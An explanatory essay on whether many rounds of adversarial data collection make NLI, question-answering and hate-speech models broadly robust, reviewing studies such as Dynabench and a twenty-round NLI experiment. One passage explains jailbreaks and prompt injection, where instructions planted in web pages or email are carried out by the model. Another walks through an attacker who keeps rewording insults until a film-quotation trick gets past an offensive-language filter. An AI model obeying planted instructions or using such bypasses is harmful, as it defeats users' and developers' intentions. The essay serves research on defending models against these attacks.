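# Whether long-run, diverse adversarial data collection eventually yields broad robustness

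## The procedure, the two predictions and three standards of robustness

Adversarial data collection gathers training examples for a machine-learning model by asking people or programs to write inputs that the model gets wrong. Developers label those inputs with the correct answers, add them to the training data and train the model again. If they repeat the cycle, so that contributors always face the newest model, the method is called dynamic adversarial data collection, and each cycle is a round. Researchers developed the method on classifiers, which sort text into categories. Chatbot developers now train their systems on collected attacks in much the same way.

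Researchers disagree about what many rounds achieve. A model trained on twenty thousand of its own failures may have become robust in general, or only to those failures and similar ones.

### One round, step by step

Suppose a chat company wants a filter that marks messages as safe or offensive. It trains a first version on rude comments from the web, then pays contributors to write messages that the filter misclassifies. One contributor types, "I bet your parents tell people you live abroad." The filter marks the message safe because it contains no swear words and no insult from the training data. This is a failure only if the message really is offensive, and the easiest way to "fool" a model is to put the wrong label on an ordinary sentence. Two other people therefore read the message without seeing the contributor's verdict. Both call it offensive, so the company keeps it.

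The company now retrains the filter on this message, the round's other finds and all the older data. The training data must also include harmless messages about parents and foreign countries, or the filter may simply learn to flag the word "parents". The contributors then test the new version. The same woman tries a close variant, about parents who introduce their son as the lodger, and the filter catches it. To earn her next bonus, she has to think of something else, perhaps a remark that is rude only as a reply to the previous message.

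The model in the loop is the version that contributors try to fool. Here it is dynamic because the company updates it every round. If it were static and never changed, she could have kept collecting bonuses for jokes about parents.

The chat filter follows an early version of the method. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) describes a repeating cycle for training detectors of offensive language. It draws on a strategy for writing secure programs and on a 2017 exercise by Ettinger and colleagues, in which "builders" made language systems and "breakers" looked for their faults. Dinan and colleagues used crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, as the breakers, then repaired the model and repeated the process. Workers submitted messages that the system marked as safe but that they considered unacceptable in friendly talk with a new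 online acquaintance. They had two tries at each point, so they could learn from the model's first answer. From the second round on, a message counted only if it got past both the original model and the latest one.

### The fault in ordinary data

Crowdworkers fall into habits when they write examples with no model to beat. This is well documented in natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). To build large NLI datasets, researchers showed workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label.

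*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that the crowd workers' shortcuts often revealed the label. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, a worker who needed a contradiction wrote that she was *not* taking money for them. For the neutral hypothesis, the worker added a purpose, writing that she was selling them to provide for her family. So many workers did the same that negation became a sign of contradiction and a stated purpose became a sign of neutrality. A model can use these patterns, which the paper calls annotation artifacts, to score well without the premise, and then fail on sentences written by people with other habits. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar patterns in data written by language models, so replacing crowd workers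 with a model does not by itself solve the problem.

A model in the loop removes the reward for these habits. If the model already treats "not" as a sign of contradiction, an ordinary contradiction with "not" in it won't fool it, and the writer has to find another way. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used this procedure to build a dataset. One passage defines a melee weapon as one for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. Asked for a contradiction, the writer offered "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and the model labelled it an entailment. Two checkers agreed with the writer and one chose "neutral". To keep an example, the researchers required two checkers to agree with the writer. A third broke ties, and they discarded any example on which the disagreement persisted. They thought the cycle could run indefinitely, as "never-ending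 learning".

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into an open web platform. A contributor writes an example, immediately sees the model's classification and its probability, and can note why the model might have been wrong. Other people then verify the examples that fooled the model. The platform opened with four tasks: NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Kiela and colleagues chose the adversarial setting because they cared more about a model's worst case than its average, and the worst case is what matters when a system deals with people in critical settings. They hoped for a "virtuous cycle" in which the current model's failures are used both to test it and to train a stronger model to replace it.

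Chatbots brought other kinds of failure. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce something its developer meant to prevent, for instance by wrapping a forbidden request in a role-play. In a prompt injection, somebody else plants instructions in material the model will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, and the model carries them out. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish the two by whose intentions the attack defeats, the designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, use "prompt injection" more broadly. They explain that planted text works because a language model receives its instructions and its data through one channel, so text meant as data can act as a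 command.

Developers look for both kinds of attack through red-teaming, organised attempts to make a system fail. Training the model on the attacks that succeed is a form of adversarial training, which means training on inputs that people or algorithms made to cause failures.

### Two predictions about the long run

The optimistic prediction is that enough rounds with enough varied contributors will produce a model that is robust in general. As an argument it has three premises:

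1. Contributors move to new failures once old ones stop working, because repeating a repaired failure earns nothing.
2. Failures are finite in kind, or they are many but share a manageable number of causes.
3. Training on one instance of a failure, or on a few, repairs the whole kind.

If all of this holds, each productive round removes some of a finite stock of vulnerabilities until none remain. Kiela and colleagues made nearly this claim when they wrote that, provided developers take the earlier rounds into account, a model's biases will be "fixed in the limit by annotators exploiting vulnerabilities". In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) more cautiously hypothesized that many rounds could together cover most of the phenomena a task involves, and they ran twenty rounds to test this. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) formalized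 the idea in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*. In their account, a learner that fits its data perfectly never repeats an error that contributors have revealed, but they also proved that progress can stall after three rounds when the fit is only approximate.

The company needs fewer rounds if each repair covers a broader "kind" of message. After the filter has trained on the joke about parents, it might catch other jokes about parents, all insults without rude words, or any message that is insincerely polite. Research on attacks has a similar concept, the attack family, which is a group of attacks that exploit the same weakness in roughly the same way. Nasr and colleagues find the optimistic premise behind a class of chatbot defences, whose designers train on a diverse set of attacks and expect protection against unseen ones.

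The sceptical prediction is that further rounds make the model robust only to the sorts of failure that contributors happened to collect. Its premises are these:

1. Training data repair only what they sample, together with a narrow margin around it.
2. Contributors sample narrowly.
3. An attacker needs only one gap.

Bowman and Dahl stated the worry about narrow sampling clearly in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021). They argued that keeping only the examples one model fails does not guarantee a valid test of the task. It can drop skills the task requires because that model already has them, and it tends to make the data less diverse. They were writing about benchmarks, the shared tests researchers use to compare models, and a developer can reduce the problem in training by mixing in ordinary data. But training data can also have poor coverage,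 meaning that they represent only a small share of the ways a model can fail. Contributors work through the same interface for the same bonus, so a trick that earns it once is worth trying again. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure might lead people to write unnatural sentences or focus on a few oddities. Kiela and colleagues conceded that crowdworkers do not represent the general population, and that a model might lose earlier repairs while contributors concentrate on a recent weakness.

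Fixing a dataset can also introduce new faults. Gururangan and colleagues considered removing every contradiction containing the word "no" from an NLI dataset. The word would then appear mostly in entailments and neutral hypotheses, and a model could learn a new false clue in place of the old one. Their example concerns filtering a finished dataset, but a round of data collection can shift the balance of words and labels in the same way.

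The optimist can be right even if contributors sample narrowly, provided each repair generalises far enough beyond its example. But even if repairs generalise quite far, the model can still fail, as the sceptic predicts, if some gap survives and somebody is looking for it. Whether anybody is looking depends on how the model is tested, so the dispute cannot be settled until "robust" is defined.

### Three standards of robustness

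Researchers use the word for at least three different achievements:

- Same-task accuracy is accuracy on fresh test examples, which other people wrote independently for the same task and the same source material as the training data.
- Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data from other sources, or data that someone built in another way. Vassilev and colleagues' definition also covers data from a different time or environment.
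- Resistance to an adaptive attacker is the ability to withstand someone who studies the finished model and searches for new failures after its training has ended.

Broad robustness means good performance by all three.

The chat filter can do well by one standard of robustness and fail another. Suppose that after ten rounds the company asks new writers for 1,000 messages, and the filter sorts 970 of them correctly. It does well by the same-task standard. Its out-of-distribution accuracy is unknown, because nobody has yet tried it on text such as comments from a football forum, where the slang is different and friends insult each other affectionately. The filter also lets through any insult written as a quotation from a film. Ordinary writers use that form about once in 10,000 messages, so a test of 1,000 messages has about a nine in ten chance of containing no example of it.

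An attacker now sends an insult, sees that the filter blocks it, and keeps rewording it until, on the sixtieth attempt, he finds the film quotation. After that, every insult he sends gets through. The filter is still 97% accurate on the company's test, but its attack success rate, the share of attack attempts on which it fails, is close to 100% for anyone who knows the trick. Both figures can be correct because the first is measured on ordinary messages and the second on attacks. Shirali and colleagues make the related point that a classifier with 95% accuracy can perform poorly in practice if the cases it is used on cluster in the remaining 5%.

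A fixed list of old attacks would not have exposed the gap either, unless it already included the film quotation. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) distinguishes prompts from a fixed set, which stay the same whatever the defence does, from an attacker who can read the responses and learn where the defence fails. The difficulty of the test then depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker may see and change and what resources they may use. An attacker who can inspect the filter's internal parameters has an easier job than one who can only send messages and read the verdicts.

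A falling failure rate is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose contributors beat the filter on 30 of every 100 attempts in the first round and on 3 of every 100 in the tenth. The filter has probably improved against people like them. Nie and colleagues treat a lower error rate as a sign of a better model, provided that the annotators' quality and the difficulty of the passages stay constant. They also limited annotators to five tries per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds. The resulting rate measures how often people find a failure within that limit, and a more patient person may find more.

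If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate for attempts of that kind could still be about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, and one who makes 500 has a chance above 99%. An attacker who learns from each reply should need fewer attempts. These figures don't cover kinds of attempt that no contributor thought of. The International AI Safety Report (2025), a review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, says that success rates for prompt injection against current language models have been falling, but sophisticated attackers still get past the safeguards.

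A record of failed attacks, however long, cannot guarantee robustness, because it covers only the people who made the attacks and the methods they tried. In cryptography, by contrast, Nasr and colleagues note that a formal definition of security covers every possible attacker within a stated limit on computation, including those who use methods nobody has yet invented.

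## A controlled experiment with twenty rounds of human-written data

Most adversarial collections with human writers stopped after a few rounds. The NLI dataset that Nie and colleagues built took three, and a hate speech dataset on the Dynabench platform took four, according to *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023), which reused both. Runs this short cannot test a prediction about the long run. Several things can also change between rounds. In the NLI collection, the first round's writers faced BERT-Large and later writers faced RoBERTa models. The third round also drew on more diverse premises, according to *Lost in Inference* (2024). Either change could explain a difference in quality between the first and third rounds' data.

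Wallace and colleagues ran the longest published experiment with human writers. They kept the premises and the type of model fixed for twenty rounds and collected ordinary data alongside the adversarial data for comparison.

### Ten paragraphs and three arms

The team chose ten paragraphs as premises and had people write new hypotheses about them in every round. Kiela, one of the co-authors, explained in the talk *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI* (2022) that using so few let the team run many rounds and gave it some hope of reaching saturation, the point at which further examples add nothing. The paragraphs also had to offer a broad range of linguistic phenomena, and the team had to be able to write a test set that covered them well.

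The starting model was RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 355 million parameters. The team had trained it on SNLI and MNLI, the standard NLI datasets, and on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia. Together these contain roughly a million examples, so the model could already do the task before the writers began.

The team then collected data in three parallel arms: one with no model in the loop, one with a static model, and one with a dynamic model retrained after each round on all the data so far.

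Dynamic data might beat ordinary data simply because writers had a model to fool, or because that model kept improving. The static arm helps separate these explanations, and only the second gives a reason to run many rounds.

Suppose a paragraph reports that a ferry began running in 1931, nine years before the bridge opened, and stopped for good in 1975. A writer working without a model might offer "The ferry began running in 1931", a correct and very easy entailment. A writer facing the static model discovers that it can't add nine to 1931, so "The bridge opened in 1940" fools it. She can keep writing statements that require date arithmetic for all twenty rounds. In the dynamic arm, these statements stop fooling the model once it has trained on enough of them. The writer then has to try something else, perhaps "The ferry was still running when the bridge opened", which requires the model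 to compare two periods.

The researchers collected 550 examples per arm each round, an average of 55 per paragraph. After twenty rounds, each arm had 11,000 examples, or about 1,100 hypotheses per paragraph. Annotators checked the labels. To compare the arms, the researchers trained the same type of model on each arm's accumulated data.

They tested these models on about 1,000 examples that experts had written about the same ten paragraphs. The experts worked without a model in the loop. A test set full of sentences that had fooled RoBERTa would have favoured the arms whose writers had tried to fool it. By the standards set out earlier, this is a test of same-task accuracy. It is demanding because the experts tried to cover many kinds of inference, while ordinary crowdworkers tend to repeat the easy kinds.

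### Ordinary data led for four rounds

The ordinary data were the best of the three over the first four rounds, by which time each arm held 2,200 examples. A likely reason is that a small set of ordinary examples covers the common relations between a paragraph and a sentence, while a small adversarial set covers a few strange ones. Bowman and Dahl's complaint that adversarial examples leave out skills the current model already has would predict much the same.

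The dynamic data then overtook the ordinary data and finished ahead. If the team had stopped after three or four rounds, as the earlier projects did, it would have reported that ordinary data were better for training. So the poor results of short collections are weaker evidence against the method than they seem. The order could also change again after round twenty.

The best model, trained on the dynamic data, got 84.4% of the expert test right. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, and from these two figures one can work out how the ordinary arm did. The dynamic model's error rate is 100 − 84.4 = 15.6%. If that is 26% lower than the ordinary model's, then

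$$\text{ordinary-data error} = \frac{15.6\%}{1 - 0.26} \approx 21.1\%,$$

which puts the ordinary model's accuracy at about 78.9%. "26% fewer errors" and "5.5 percentage points more accurate" describe the same result, though the first sounds a good deal larger.

People scored 93.2% on the same test. Some of their errors presumably reflect sentences on which careful readers disagree, so 93.2% is a more sensible target than 100%. The ordinary model fell about 14.3 points short of it and the dynamic model 8.8 points short, so replacing ordinary data with dynamic data closed a little under two fifths of the gap. That is a substantial gain from changing how people write the same number of examples. But the dynamic model still gets roughly one in six expert questions wrong, even though it has trained on the paragraphs 1,100 times each and the experts weren't trying to fool it.

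### Chance, cost and the choice of model

The researchers checked the differences with McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same questions. It counts only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, and tests whether they favour one model by more than would be expected by chance.

The published accuracies are enough to show that the lead over ordinary data passes this test. On 1,000 questions the ordinary model makes about 211 errors and the dynamic model 156, a difference of 55. The number of questions on which exactly one model fails can't exceed 211 + 156 = 367, which would require that they never fail on the same question. Dividing the difference by the square root of that number gives the test statistic in the case least favourable to the dynamic data:

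$$z \geq \frac{55}{\sqrt{367}} \approx 2.9.$$

If the models' errors were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 200 tests. The models surely share many errors, which makes the evidence stronger.

McNemar's test accounts only for chance variation in the choice of test questions. A different group of writers might have found other weaknesses, in another order, and produced a better or worse dataset. Estimating this variation would take several complete runs of twenty rounds.

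The three arms have the same number of examples, but a developer with a fixed budget cares about the number of examples per dollar. If adversarial examples cost more to collect, the same money would buy a larger ordinary dataset, and the dynamic arm's advantage would shrink. Kiela acknowledged in his talk that adversarial data are expensive, but he also described work on question answering in which a generative model suggested questions to the writers. Traditional writing took a median of 56.3 seconds per example. With a model to fool and another model making suggestions, the median fell to 43.8 seconds, and the share of examples that fooled the model rose from 0.63% to 6.08%. The extra cost may therefore be avoidable, at least for some tasks.

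The dynamic data might also have been useful only to RoBERTa, since the writers had spent twenty rounds learning that one model's quirks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained ALBERT, which had played no part in the collection, on the same data. It benefited from the dynamic data too, so at least some of what the writers found must have been difficult for more than one model. However, RoBERTa and ALBERT are both based on BERT, so they probably share many weaknesses that a model of another design would not have.

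### What the writers wrote

Wallace and colleagues found that the dynamic examples were more varied in vocabulary and sentence structure than those written by contributors who had no model to fool. This is evidence against the sceptic's expectation that contributors will repeat whatever trick works. The dynamic examples were also more difficult and contained fewer annotation artifacts, the accidental clues that give away a label.

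This is the experiment's strongest evidence for the optimist's first premise, that contributors move on when old failures stop working. It also goes against Bowman and Dahl's expectation that adversarial collection would make data less diverse. Kiela presented the result in his talk under the heading "Diversity is key".

The experiment can't quite establish that diversity caused the improvement, because the dynamic data differed from the ordinary data in several ways. The better model may have done better because its examples were more varied, because they were harder or because they lacked the clues. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change one property of the ordinary data at a time, for instance by removing near-duplicates until its vocabulary was as varied as that of the dynamic data.

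Variety of wording is also an imperfect sign of coverage. "The bridge opened in 1940" and "Nine years separate the two openings" share few words and differ in grammar, but a model that cannot do arithmetic with dates may fail on both for the same reason. Fifty such sentences would score well for diversity but represent only one way of failing. Conversely, two sentences that differ only in using "some" instead of "all" may test quite different abilities.

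### No gain on tests from elsewhere

The researchers also ran their models on two tests unrelated to the ten paragraphs. Training on twenty rounds of dynamic data gave no better results there than training on twenty rounds of ordinary data, and none of the three models did noticeably better or worse than the starting model, which was not trained on any of the new examples.

One of the tests was HANS, a set of examples generated from templates to catch models that rely on shortcuts. A model may learn, for example, that a premise usually entails a hypothesis made entirely of its words. This shortcut fails on HANS pairs like "The judge was warned by the lawyer" and "The judge warned the lawyer", where the second sentence reuses the content words of the first but does not follow from it. According to *Lost in Inference*, no leading model could solve such examples when HANS came out.

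The other test was MNLI-mismatched, a part of the MNLI dataset with kinds of text absent from its training portion. It measures whether a model can do the same task when the subject and style change.

An optimist can fairly argue that the experiment was too small to move either test score, whatever the quality of the data. It added 11,000 examples based on ten paragraphs, compared with about a million examples in the starting datasets. The starting model had also already trained on MNLI, so it probably had little left to gain on a test built by the same project.

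That defence works better for MNLI-mismatched than for HANS. Adversarial collection is mainly supposed to remove shortcuts, and the dynamic data did contain fewer of the accidental clues that shortcuts depend on. If training on this data had made the model less reliant on shortcuts in general, its HANS score should have improved. It seems more likely that the model learned to avoid certain mistakes about these ten paragraphs, or about sentences written in this style, and otherwise still relied on shortcuts.

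The result also counts mildly against critics who expected adversarial data to do harm. If the writers had drifted towards unnatural sentences and the model had adjusted to them, its accuracy on other text should have dropped, but it didn't. This might not hold with ten or a hundred times as much adversarial data, and Kiela listed the naturalness of such data among the questions that still needed work.

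Kiela later presented the experiment as promising evidence for a "virtuous cycle" in which the models get stronger over time. Shirali and colleagues cited it, together with a one-round randomised study of question answering, as evidence that adversarial collection does not necessarily improve performance or robustness. Both descriptions are accurate. Kiela was describing the expert test on the ten paragraphs, where the method succeeded, while the second description fits the results on HANS and MNLI-mismatched, where it did not. Both results count equally in judging whether the method produces broad robustness.

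### Twenty rounds as a stand-in for years

Wallace and colleagues stopped after twenty rounds because accuracy on their validation data, the examples they set aside to monitor progress, was levelling off. Their paper's title refers to adversarial data "in the limit", and they thought they had come near a limit because of this levelling.

Some of the flattening would have happened anyway. The second round doubled the dataset from 550 examples to 1,100, while the twentieth added 550 examples to 10,450, an increase of about 5%. Machine-learning models commonly gain a similar amount from each doubling of their data, and the curve for such a model flattens from round to round even if the model hasn't reached a ceiling. Doubling the data again would have taken another twenty rounds. A flat stretch over the last few rounds could therefore reflect either a real ceiling or ordinary diminishing returns.

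If the ceiling was real, it counts against the optimistic view. The best model was still 8.8 points below people when progress slowed. The writers may have run out of ideas, or the model may have been too small to learn from the ideas they had. Either way, the process would have stopped removing failures while many remained, even with only ten paragraphs to cover. If the ceiling was not real, the limit is still unknown. It has been proved that progress can stall after three rounds, but that did not happen in this experiment, since the dynamic arm took the lead after the fourth.

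It is harder to judge whether twenty rounds on ten paragraphs can represent a much longer project. The researchers argue that they can, because saturation depends on how thoroughly people have searched each paragraph, and a small set of paragraphs lets a team reach in months a density that would take a normal project years. The arithmetic supports them, since collecting 1,100 hypotheses for each of 10,000 paragraphs would take 11 million examples, far more than any human-written NLI dataset contains.

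The argument assumes that a model's failures depend mostly on the hypotheses. If a model can't compare dates, a few hundred attempts on one paragraph containing dates will reveal the problem, and a thousand more paragraphs would only reveal it again. But some failures depend on the premise. A paragraph of legal text with three nested exceptions can defeat a model in ways that no hypothesis about a ferry will reveal. A project that ran for years would keep adding new premises of this sort, which more rounds on the same ten paragraphs would never do.

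A related problem is that the test set uses the same ten paragraphs as the training data, so a model can improve its score by learning their contents. After training on a thousand statements about the ferry and the bridge, it may have more or less memorized the answers to most reasonable questions about them. This was possible in all three arms, so it doesn't explain why the dynamic data did best, but the model would probably score below 84.4% on a new paragraph. Future experimenters could easily check this by withholding a few paragraphs from the writers and using them only for the final test.

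### Work since 2022

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment since it was published in May 2022, or to have run a longer one with human writers. The central finding, that dynamic data overtake ordinary data after several rounds, is still based on one run on one task, with a model that is very small by current standards.

The closest successor is a German hate speech dataset, described in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider, 2024). The researchers collected 10,996 examples over four rounds, almost the same number as one arm of the NLI experiment. They worried that individual writers have limited creativity, so they changed the method each round. In the first round, writers invented examples freely. In the second, they checked translations of English examples that had fooled the model, and in the third, they checked newspaper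 sentences that the model had wrongly flagged. In the fourth, they edited difficult examples so that the correct label changed.

The classifier's macro F1, a score that gives hateful and harmless text equal weight, rose by 18 to 20 points on the project's own test data and on HateCheck, a separate suite of artificial test sentences. Earlier rounds contributed more than later ones. The score dropped slightly on web comments, the kind of text the classifier had started on. The gain on HateCheck is a better result on outside data than the NLI experiment achieved, but every round of new data was adversarial, so it is unclear how much of the gain ordinary examples would have produced.

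Goldzycher and colleagues also found that adding data from one collection method could harm the classifier in a way that adding a mixture did not. The original classifier recognised 93.6% of HateCheck's direct threats. That figure fell by 37.9 percentage points when they added 800 examples from the fourth round alone, but was back at its original level when they added the data from all four rounds.

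Other recent work replaces the human writers with language models. In *Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), one model writes hypotheses, and the system keeps those that the target model gets wrong, provided three other models all agree on the label. The system then groups the failures by type and learns which types are most useful for retraining. A smaller version of RoBERTa improved from 75.04% to 80.95% on Adversarial NLI, and from 54.67% to 71.99% on MNLI. The cycle can therefore work without people, but this experiment didn't test what happens when human writers continue for years. The low starting score on MNLI also left much more room for improvement than Wallace and colleagues' model had. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied machine-written attacks on AI agents and found that updating the attacks over ten rounds clearly helped on familiar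 kinds of scenario, but the gain on unfamiliar kinds could have been due to chance.

The twenty-round experiment did not test a mixture of ordinary and adversarial examples. Such a mixture might have beaten both, since the ordinary data were better early on and the dynamic adversarial data were better later. Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023) tested related mixtures in *Effects of Human Adversarial and Affable Samples on BERT Generalization*. Their adversarial examples were copies of existing ones, edited slightly to reverse the correct label, such as a film review changed from favourable to unfavourable. They held the size of the training set constant and varied the share of these examples. As a rule of thumb, 10 to 30% worked best, and larger shares brought no further benefit or did harm.

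In their results for BERT, trained on 2,000 film reviews, the effect of adding adversarial examples depended on the test. On other edited film reviews, accuracy rose from 86.5% with no adversarial examples to 89.2% when they made up 10% of the training data and 92.9% at 90%. On Twitter posts, it rose from 73.0% to 77.8% and then fell to 70.4% at the same shares, though the Twitter scores varied by several points between runs. A developer who tested only on edited reviews would have kept adding adversarial examples and ended up with a model that did worse on Twitter than one trained on fewer.

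## Shorter human collections tested on other data

The twenty-round experiment had only two outside tests, and adversarial data did no better than ordinary data on either. Other teams ran one to four rounds, but most used thousands of passages instead of ten, and one tested its models on twelve outside datasets.

### A randomised trial in question answering

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran a single round of data collection with unusually good controls. They took the first 100 words of 10,000 Wikipedia articles and had crowdworkers write questions whose answers were phrases in those passages. They randomly assigned the workers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, a language model of similar design, and the third wrote questions without a model. All workers earned 75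 cents for writing five questions about a passage. Those with a model to fool earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled it, so they could double their pay.

Without random assignment, the people who like playing against a model might be better writers, and their skill could be mistaken for an effect of the method. A total of 741 people wrote questions, producing roughly 50,000 per group. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

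The researchers then separated two steps that adversarial data collection usually combines, writing questions to fool a model and selecting those that succeed. For each passage, they counted how many of the five questions had fooled BERT. If two had, for example, they put those two into one training set, two drawn at random from all five into another, and two ordinary questions about the same passage into a third. Each set held about 11,300 questions. They did the same for ELECTRA.

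They tested the resulting models on three adversarial datasets from an earlier project and on twelve datasets from a 2019 competition, which cover material such as biomedical papers, school textbooks, news and trivia. The table gives averages of their published scores for the BERT collection. A score is the percentage of questions on which the model's answer exactly matches the reference answer.

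| Training questions | RoBERTa, 3 adversarial sets | RoBERTa, 12 outside sets | BERT, 3 adversarial sets | BERT, 12 outside sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Random draw from the same writers | 33.5 | 42.6 | 19.5 | 30.2 |
| Ordinary | 24.3 | 43.9 | 17.7 | 33.2 |

RoBERTa gained eight or nine points on the adversarial tests but scored lower on the outside ones. BERT did significantly better when trained on ordinary questions on nine of the twelve outside datasets, and the gap exceeded ten points on about half of the twelve. RoBERTa did better when trained on the questions that had fooled BERT than on ordinary questions on only one outside dataset, DROP, which was also collected with a model in the loop.

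Most of the loss came from keeping only the examples that fooled the model. Asking people to fool a model lowered RoBERTa's score on outside data by 1.3 points, and the selection lowered it by another 4.6. For BERT, the drops were 3.0 and 6.7 points. The selection didn't help on the adversarial tests either, where the random draw did slightly better. Kaushik and colleagues likewise concluded that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding.

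One reason may be that the questions that fooled BERT covered a narrower range. In samples of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the held-out ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the randomly drawn adversarial questions and 50 of those that had fooled BERT. The counts for "who" were 220, 182 and 159. BERT was probably good at finding names and dates, so workers had little reason to ask for them. Wrongly marked answers may be another reason, since other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions.

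### Stronger models in the loop

The three adversarial test sets came from *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), which also studied question answering but varied the strength of the model that the writers had to fool. The weakest model was BiDAF, an older design that lacks the broad training on general text that BERT and RoBERTa receive. RoBERTa was the strongest. Writers fooled BiDAF on 59.4% of attempts, BERT on 47.1% and RoBERTa on 44.0%. The team collected 10,000 training questions against each model and, for comparison, took 10,000 ordinary ones from SQuAD, a standard dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages.

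The stronger the model in the loop, the less the data collected with it helped on ordinary questions. The scores below are F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the reference answer. Natural Questions consists of real search queries.

| RoBERTa's training questions | SQuAD | Natural Questions | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (SQuAD) | 82.8 | 62.8 | 39.4 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 55.4 |
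| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 52.6 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 51.2 |

Of the four question sets, the one written against BiDAF was the best training data for both outside datasets. A writer can fool a weak model with a question only slightly less obvious than usual, and such questions are probably still much like the ones people normally ask. RoBERTa already answers those questions, so people writing against it had to ask more unusual ones.

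In a long collection the model in the loop gets stronger every round, so the later rounds may produce data more like the last row. The comparison is loose, because RoBERTa was stronger due to its design and general training and had not trained on earlier rounds of attacks. The decline may also come from errors in the training sets, which may be more common the stronger the model was. The questions became harder for people too. Non-experts scored 78.5 on the BiDAF questions and 73.7 on the RoBERTa questions, and the share that checkers could answer fell from 88% to 83%. Bartolo and colleagues removed the unanswerable questions from their test sets but did not run this check on the training sets.

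Some of the failures were also specific to one training run. When the team retrained BERT on the same data with a different random starting point, it correctly answered about 19% of the test questions that the original had got completely wrong. Question writers can't tell these failures from real gaps in what BERT can do.

One result does favour the optimistic view. On questions written to fool it, RoBERTa scored 22.1 after training on ordinary questions, 41.0 after training on other questions written to fool it, and 39.9 after training on questions written to fool BiDAF. Training on the failures of a much weaker model therefore helped RoBERTa nearly as much as training on its own, as one would expect if many failures share a manageable number of causes.

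### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

For Adversarial NLI, Nie and colleagues collected about 17,000 training examples in the first round, 45,000 in the second and 100,000 in the third. The share of attempts that produced a confirmed failure fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second, then rose slightly to 8.6% in the third, when new kinds of text were added. On Wikipedia passages alone, the third-round share fell to 6.9%.

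These rates suggest steady progress, but BERT's accuracy on each round's test set looks rather different. Guessing would score about 33%.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| Plus all three rounds | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 |

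The model's accuracy on the first test set is zero by design, because that set contains only examples that fooled it. Training on each round's examples improved accuracy a great deal on that round's test but very little on the next round's. The first round's 17,000 examples raised accuracy on the third round's test by half a point, and the first two rounds together raised it to chance.

The sceptic predicts this, but the test sets exaggerate it. To enter the second round's test set, an example had to fool a RoBERTa model that had already trained on the first round, so the set leaves out most of the weaknesses that training on the first round had fixed. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) describes the same mechanism. A model that trains on the first round should improve at numerical examples, and writers should then move towards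 whatever still fools it. Writers did move away from numerical reasoning, which appeared in 38% of the first round's examples and 32% of the second's, and became much rarer in the third.

The team also used outside tests, which nobody had selected in this way, including a set of "stress tests" that measure how well an NLI model handles particular difficulties. Adding the three adversarial rounds raised RoBERTa's score on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, and on antonyms from 81.6% to 85.9%. But its score on negation rose only from 61.9% to 62.2%, and on spelling errors from 86.2% to 86.3%. Its score on word overlap, which tests whether irrelevant shared words cause errors, fell from 67.9% to 67.4%.

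So adversarial data can improve performance on tests from other sources. By far the largest gain was in numerical reasoning, which writers had used in about a third of the examples in the first two rounds. This fits the view that training corrects only the kinds of failure included in its data, though the gain extended well beyond the original sentences.

### Four rounds of hate speech

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, hired and trained twenty annotators instead of using an anonymous crowd. Over four rounds, the annotators wrote 41,255 entries, both hateful and harmless, to trick a RoBERTa classifier first trained on about 470,000 existing examples. Their success rate fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three. The classifier may have stopped improving by the last round, or its improvement may have been offset by the annotators,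 who were also getting better at tricking it.

Here too, training on the first round's data helped little on later rounds. The starting classifier had a macro F1 of 60.9 on the fourth round's test set, and adding the first round's data did not change it. Adding the second round's data raised it to 74.8, and adding the third round's raised it to 76.0.

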